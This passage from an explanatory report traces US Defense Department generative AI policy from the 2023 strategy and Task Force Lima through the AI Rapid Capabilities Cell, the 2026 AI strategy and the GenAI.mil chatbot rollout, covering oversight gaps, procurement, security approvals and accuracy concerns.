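The strategy set a single deadline, giving each component 60 days from publication, or until January 1, 2024, to name the office responsible for carrying it out. Components would assess the maturity of their data and adapt the work accordingly. The CDAO promised an annual review, performance indicators and fuller guidance, which Martell expected within a couple of months.

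The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) found that the implementation plan was overdue and still a draft in June 2024. The CDAO replied that it had emailed its guidance to data leaders across the department in March and had followed it ever since. (Its letter gives the year as 2023, before the strategy came out, but GAO dates the guidance to March 2024.) The office argued that the guidance needed no separate formal approval because Hicks had already signed the strategy. The inspector general closed the recommendation after receiving a finished version.

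Representatives of 44 organizations had attended working group meetings on the strategy in March and May 2024, but the group was still working out how to measure progress. GAO closed its recommendations on the subject because the guidance contained a process for annual reviews and for developing indicators. The closure does not show that adoption had improved. The department does not appear to have published the indicators or the results of any annual review.

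The DoD Inspector General also found confusion about who was in charge. The CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and more than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that the CDAO had absorbed. The CDAO received a charter in November 2024, but a directive defining the components' roles was still unfinished in August 2026, when officials told GAO they expected to complete it by April 2027.

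By then the CDAO no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The department had placed it under the research and engineering office in August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate report from October 2026. Some analysts warned that this could sideline AI work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it helped his office move faster. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

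### The 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy under Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth. He didn't mention or cancel the 2023 strategy, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, so the new strategy presumably prevails where the two conflict. That April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared its own AI strategy for publication, citing both strategies as its authority.

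Hegseth kept several of the earlier ideas, including catalogs of the department's data, experiments with users and feedback within days. He was willing to accept much more risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by law, and told the CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release.

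The 30-day target addresses the commercial models that the 2023 text left out, but it makes learning from deployment harder. A new model may fix the old one's errors and introduce others, so what users have learned about the old errors may no longer apply.

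## What Task Force Lima did, what it concluded and what followed

Hicks had left the detailed questions about generative AI to Task Force Lima, and Captain Lugo had 18 months to answer them, until about February 2025. In November 2023 he led a core team of roughly 15 people. Close to 500 others helped alongside their normal jobs, although Lugo told DefenseScoop that some were only "watching from the bleachers".

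### Learn, accelerate and guide

Lugo divided the plan into three phases. In the "learn" phase, his team asked the department who was using generative AI and who wanted to. By that November, the team had received more than 180 use cases. Some were projects already under way, while others were proposals or ideas the team wanted to know more about. The department also asked industry about technical obstacles and received more than 120 responses.

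In the "accelerate" phase, the team would work with units that already used a model routinely and collect what it needed from them to write test methods, risk assessments and techniques for reducing errors. In the "guide" phase, it would compile this material for the CDAO Council, which would decide what became policy. The task force could not issue rules, but it influenced policy long before the last phase by drafting the department's interim guidance in 2023.

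Lugo began with "low-risk mission areas". One project would use the military's many personnel publications to answer questions about procedures. A sergeant might ask how much leave she gets after adopting a child. In a typical design, the software searches the regulations for relevant passages, and the model then writes an answer from them. A personnel clerk can check the answer against the regulation and usually correct a mistake before it does much harm.

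In February 2024, Lugo estimated that people were only asking for a chatbot in roughly 60 percent of the use cases, Nextgov reported. That is more than 100 of the 180 cases. One shared service could have met many of these requests, although a general chatbot fits the department's ethical principles poorly.

By the end, the task force had looked at hundreds of use cases and built a community of more than 800 people in the department, universities and industry, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. Lugo said his team gave units information to help them decide but "would not make decisions for anyone".

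### The findings, and why pilots stayed small

The CDAO published the task force's conclusions in a three-page executive summary in December 2024. The office saw opportunities throughout operational and administrative work, but wrote that units would have to experiment to realize them. Units were already running pilots but were meeting serious problems, especially when they tried to expand them. The CDAO attributed these problems to the technology's limits, to shortages of skilled people and of the processing capacity needed to train or run models, and to procurement and security rules that did not suit generative AI.

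Suppose the personnel chatbot works well for 200 people at one headquarters, and the Army wants to offer it to 200,000. The specialists at the headquarters may have caught the false answers by reading them, but they cannot do that for the whole Army, so someone has to measure how often the model is wrong. The CDAO listed limited testing techniques among the technology's problems, along with poor explainability. If the chatbot gives two soldiers different answers to the same question, its developers may be unable to find out why, and so cannot be sure that a correction will work for similar questions. Security flaws also matter more at that scale, because an attacker who finds one can affect many more people.

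If users ask questions at the same rate, a thousand times as many users need roughly a thousand times as much computing power. The CDAO wrote that even the most advanced pilots were already short of it. Many pilots had also depended on "visionary leaders with deep technical knowledge" who could work with commercial developers. A personnel office on another base may have no such leader, or anyone to warn its staff when the tool is likely to fail.

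Procurement rules designed for hardware cause a different kind of delay. They suit products that change little after delivery, such as trucks. A company may replace its language model several times a year, and each new version needs its own testing. An office can therefore take so long to buy a model that the supplier has already replaced it by the time it arrives.

The Army would also need an authority to operate (ATO), the formal security approval that allows a system to run on a military network. An authorizing official examines the system and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A pilot can start with an interim authorization to test, but wider use requires the full approval. If an official at another command does not accept the first official's decision, the developers have to repeat much of the process. New security problems can also appear faster than officials can review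 the old ones. Approval would mean only that the system was secure enough for the network, not that the chatbot gave the right answer about adoption leave.

### Recommendations and next steps

The CDAO's first recommendation was to keep running pilots quickly and give them more help. Pilot teams would get easier access to computing power and commercial experts, licenses for the newest models, and provisional approvals for language models on the main commercial clouds. Testers would join the pilot teams, and users would get training and plain-language guidance.

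The second was to rely on industry and universities for most technical improvements, including fewer hallucinations, and to reserve the department's own research for military tasks that commercial products could not handle. This was in line with the 2023 strategy, which favored buying over building. The third was to expand the best pilot projects by simplifying policies, teaching more of the workforce about AI and securing enough compute, some of it for classified work.

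The CDAO also recommended closing the task force as an independent unit and dividing its work among the responsible offices. The division was rather nominal, because the CDAO named itself the lead for all eight next steps it listed. These included making ATOs acceptable across the department, writing a plan for buying generative AI, and maintaining a dashboard that showed commands which language models were already approved.

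The next steps also included expanding two secure chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, because the CDAO worried that employees would reveal sensitive information in questions to public ones. Providing an approved tool also addressed Chaillan's objection to the Space Force ban. The Air Force had developed NIPRGPT as an experiment and named it after the Pentagon's unclassified network. CamoGPT came from the Army.

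The summary contains no error rates or thresholds for use. The CDAO did not name a pilot that had succeeded or failed, or say how many of the use cases had become working tools. It told leaders to deploy generative AI only in situations "for which it is well suited", which is vague enough that two commanders could reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

The task force's full report may have answered some of these questions, but it does not appear to be public. When Plumb announced that the report was complete, she said the office was releasing the executive summary, according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. In July 2026 the *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page on the CDAO's website still offered only that summary.

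### The closure in December 2024

In July 2024 Plumb said the report was in its final stages and due in August (DiNardo, 2024, *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*). The executive summary cites a memorandum on AI and national security that President Biden signed that October, so the CDAO was still working on at least the summary after the due date. Plumb announced the task force's closure on December 11, about two months before its 18 months ended and 40 days before the administration left office.

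Plumb announced a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, on the same day. The CDAO would run it with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The cell would try out a tool, judge whether it worked and whether people used it, and then find a way to buy it for wider use. Plumb said its purpose was to carry out the task force's recommendations.

The task force had sorted its use cases into 15 areas, which the cell took over. The CDAO listed eight for warfighting: intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, information operations, operational planning, support for commanders' decisions, weapons development and testing, and drones and other autonomous systems. The other seven were for management: finance, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal work, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity.

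DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* gave a breakdown of the initial $100 million, which came from the 2024 and 2025 research budgets:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts for small businesses developing generative AI | about $40 million |
| Four pilots using the most advanced models | $35 million |
| Compute and "sandboxes", closed environments for experiments | $20 million |
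| Quick trials centered on users | about $5 million |

Two of the four pilots were for warfighting and two for management, and they were to run in 90-day increments. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* quotes Plumb as saying the task force was closing because it had made "so much progress" in 12 months that the department could move on to "actual execution".

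Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director, called it "the natural evolution of Task Force Lima", and a good deal of evidence supports that description. The cell kept the task force's use cases and some of its leaders, and it spent money on pilots and computing, as the CDAO had recommended. Lugo told GovCIO Media & Research that the task force's knowledge would carry over and that nobody had "burned all the documents".

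Lugo had started with low-risk work, but the cell's list included weapons development and autonomous systems. Using a model to help engineers test a weapon is very different from letting it fire one. The CDAO still had not published a maturity model for judging whether language models were ready for such work.

Plumb could not say when the new tools would be ready, because that depended on how they performed in testing. She said the department needed its own reliability standards, which would differ by use, but gave no figures. She described the department's method as "better brakes make faster trains". Lugo said his biggest lesson was to keep a human in the loop, since this was "not 'fire and forget' technology".

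The strongest evidence against a smooth handover is that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes GAO's October 2026 report. Under Hicks's 2023 memo, components were supposed to compare lessons at the council. It was the department's main forum for sharing what it learned from its experiments, which continued during the gap. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including their work on the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems in those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's duties and how often it meets.

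### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for the department's workforce of more than three million. It began with a government version of Google's Gemini. He told everyone to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". A message saying "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and some Army staff wondered whether they had been hacked, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025).

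A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in February 2026 that 1.1 million people had used the service, and by then all but one of the military services had made it their preferred AI platform. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December. The daily figure is probably a mistake. Two weeks later the CDAO (2026) said that just over 1.6 million people had used the service since its launch, so Michael's figure would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried it used it daily.

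The latest figure, reported in September, is more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is a very large number for a service less than a year old, but it does not measure how often the answers were right.

ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot first developed by Elon Musk's xAI, joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that all three had approval for sensitive unclassified information. Anthropic's Claude was also on the original list, but the company wanted contract terms barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose, then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products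 from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless".

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that approvals remained slow. Hegseth's strategy had set a 30-day target for new models. OpenAI announced the plan in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and in June Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported an early July debut in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. The department missed that date by almost two months. Tucker (2026) mentioned months of security testing in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

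### Training, checking and errors

Joint Base San Antonio told its staff at the launch that online training was available and that the tool included reminders to double-check its answers. People who spoke to DefenseScoop that month said the department had provided no formal training or full guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the service until someone told him which tasks it was for. Michael said that by June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list. Those 50,000 were about one in 30 of the users he claimed, although some other users may have learned from the online material.

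Early users had mixed experiences. An infantry corporal wrote whole sets of standard procedures with the tool and said it covered points he had not considered, but he stressed that people had to check its facts. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, though they lacked the military's standard terms and contained some generic filler. These are anecdotes from the first days of the service, but both men knew enough about the work to judge the answers, which was Martell's condition for using language models safely.

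A defense official made a more serious complaint about the service's sources. Earlier military chatbots could search documents that a unit had chosen. By default, the official said, the new service also drew on stored web pages, which was "catastrophic for accuracy". In the personnel example, an old blog post about adoption leave might end up in the answer alongside the current regulation. Users could turn this feature off, but the official thought few would know to look for the setting. Google said the service looked up information before answering and pointed to a document on how it selects sources, but it did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions.

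Michael said there was "risk in everything" but that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clear policies. He compared it with a web browser, which people can also use in ways the department forbids. The comparison works for misuse but not for errors, because a reader can usually see who published a web page, whereas a chatbot can merge a good source and a bad one into one fluent answer.

Michael also cited an annual report to Congress that would normally take 200 hours of staff time and now took five. That is a very large saving if accurate, but it depends partly on how much checking the five hours include. Staff cuts may make checking harder. According to DefenseScoop (2026), a department official acknowledged in April 2026 that the department had lost "some really, really good people" and presented GenAI.mil as help for those who remained. If the people who left were the ones who knew the regulations,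 their colleagues will miss more of the chatbot's errors.

The computer scientist Jim Purtilo warned at the launch that the more a team relies on AI, the more critical thinking its members need. He told ClearanceJobs (2025) that failing to study the effects in detail would be a missed opportunity. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the department and three other agencies, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically.

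### What came from the task force

Lugo's task force drafted the interim guidance, and Plumb said the department had created the Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out the task force's recommendations.

The connection with GenAI.mil is looser. The service gives staff the secure alternative to public chatbots that the CDAO recommended in 2024, and it meets the demand behind about 60 percent of Lugo's use cases. But the department retired NIPRGPT instead of expanding it, and one defense official said people were "furious" that the new service could do less. Federal News Network reported that GenAI.mil is also one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the January 2026 strategy, so it belongs to Hegseth's program. OpenAI described its version of ChatGPT as building on an earlier pilot with the CDAO, which provides an indirect link. Commercial chatbots are so widely available that the department might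 well have bought one even if Hicks had never created the task force.

The personnel-policy idea has a similar history. In June 2026 the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. Users could then ask Gemini about those documents, much as Lugo had described in 2023. But GAMECHANGER is older than the task force, and the CDAO attributed the move to Hegseth's strategy.

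The compute shortage persisted in 2026, on a much larger scale. The CDAO had set aside $20 million for computing and sandboxes in 2024, while the department requested close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure for fiscal year 2027. The advice to put testers inside the pilots is the hardest to check for results, because the department does not appear to have published findings from the cell's four pilots or an error rate for GenAI.mil.
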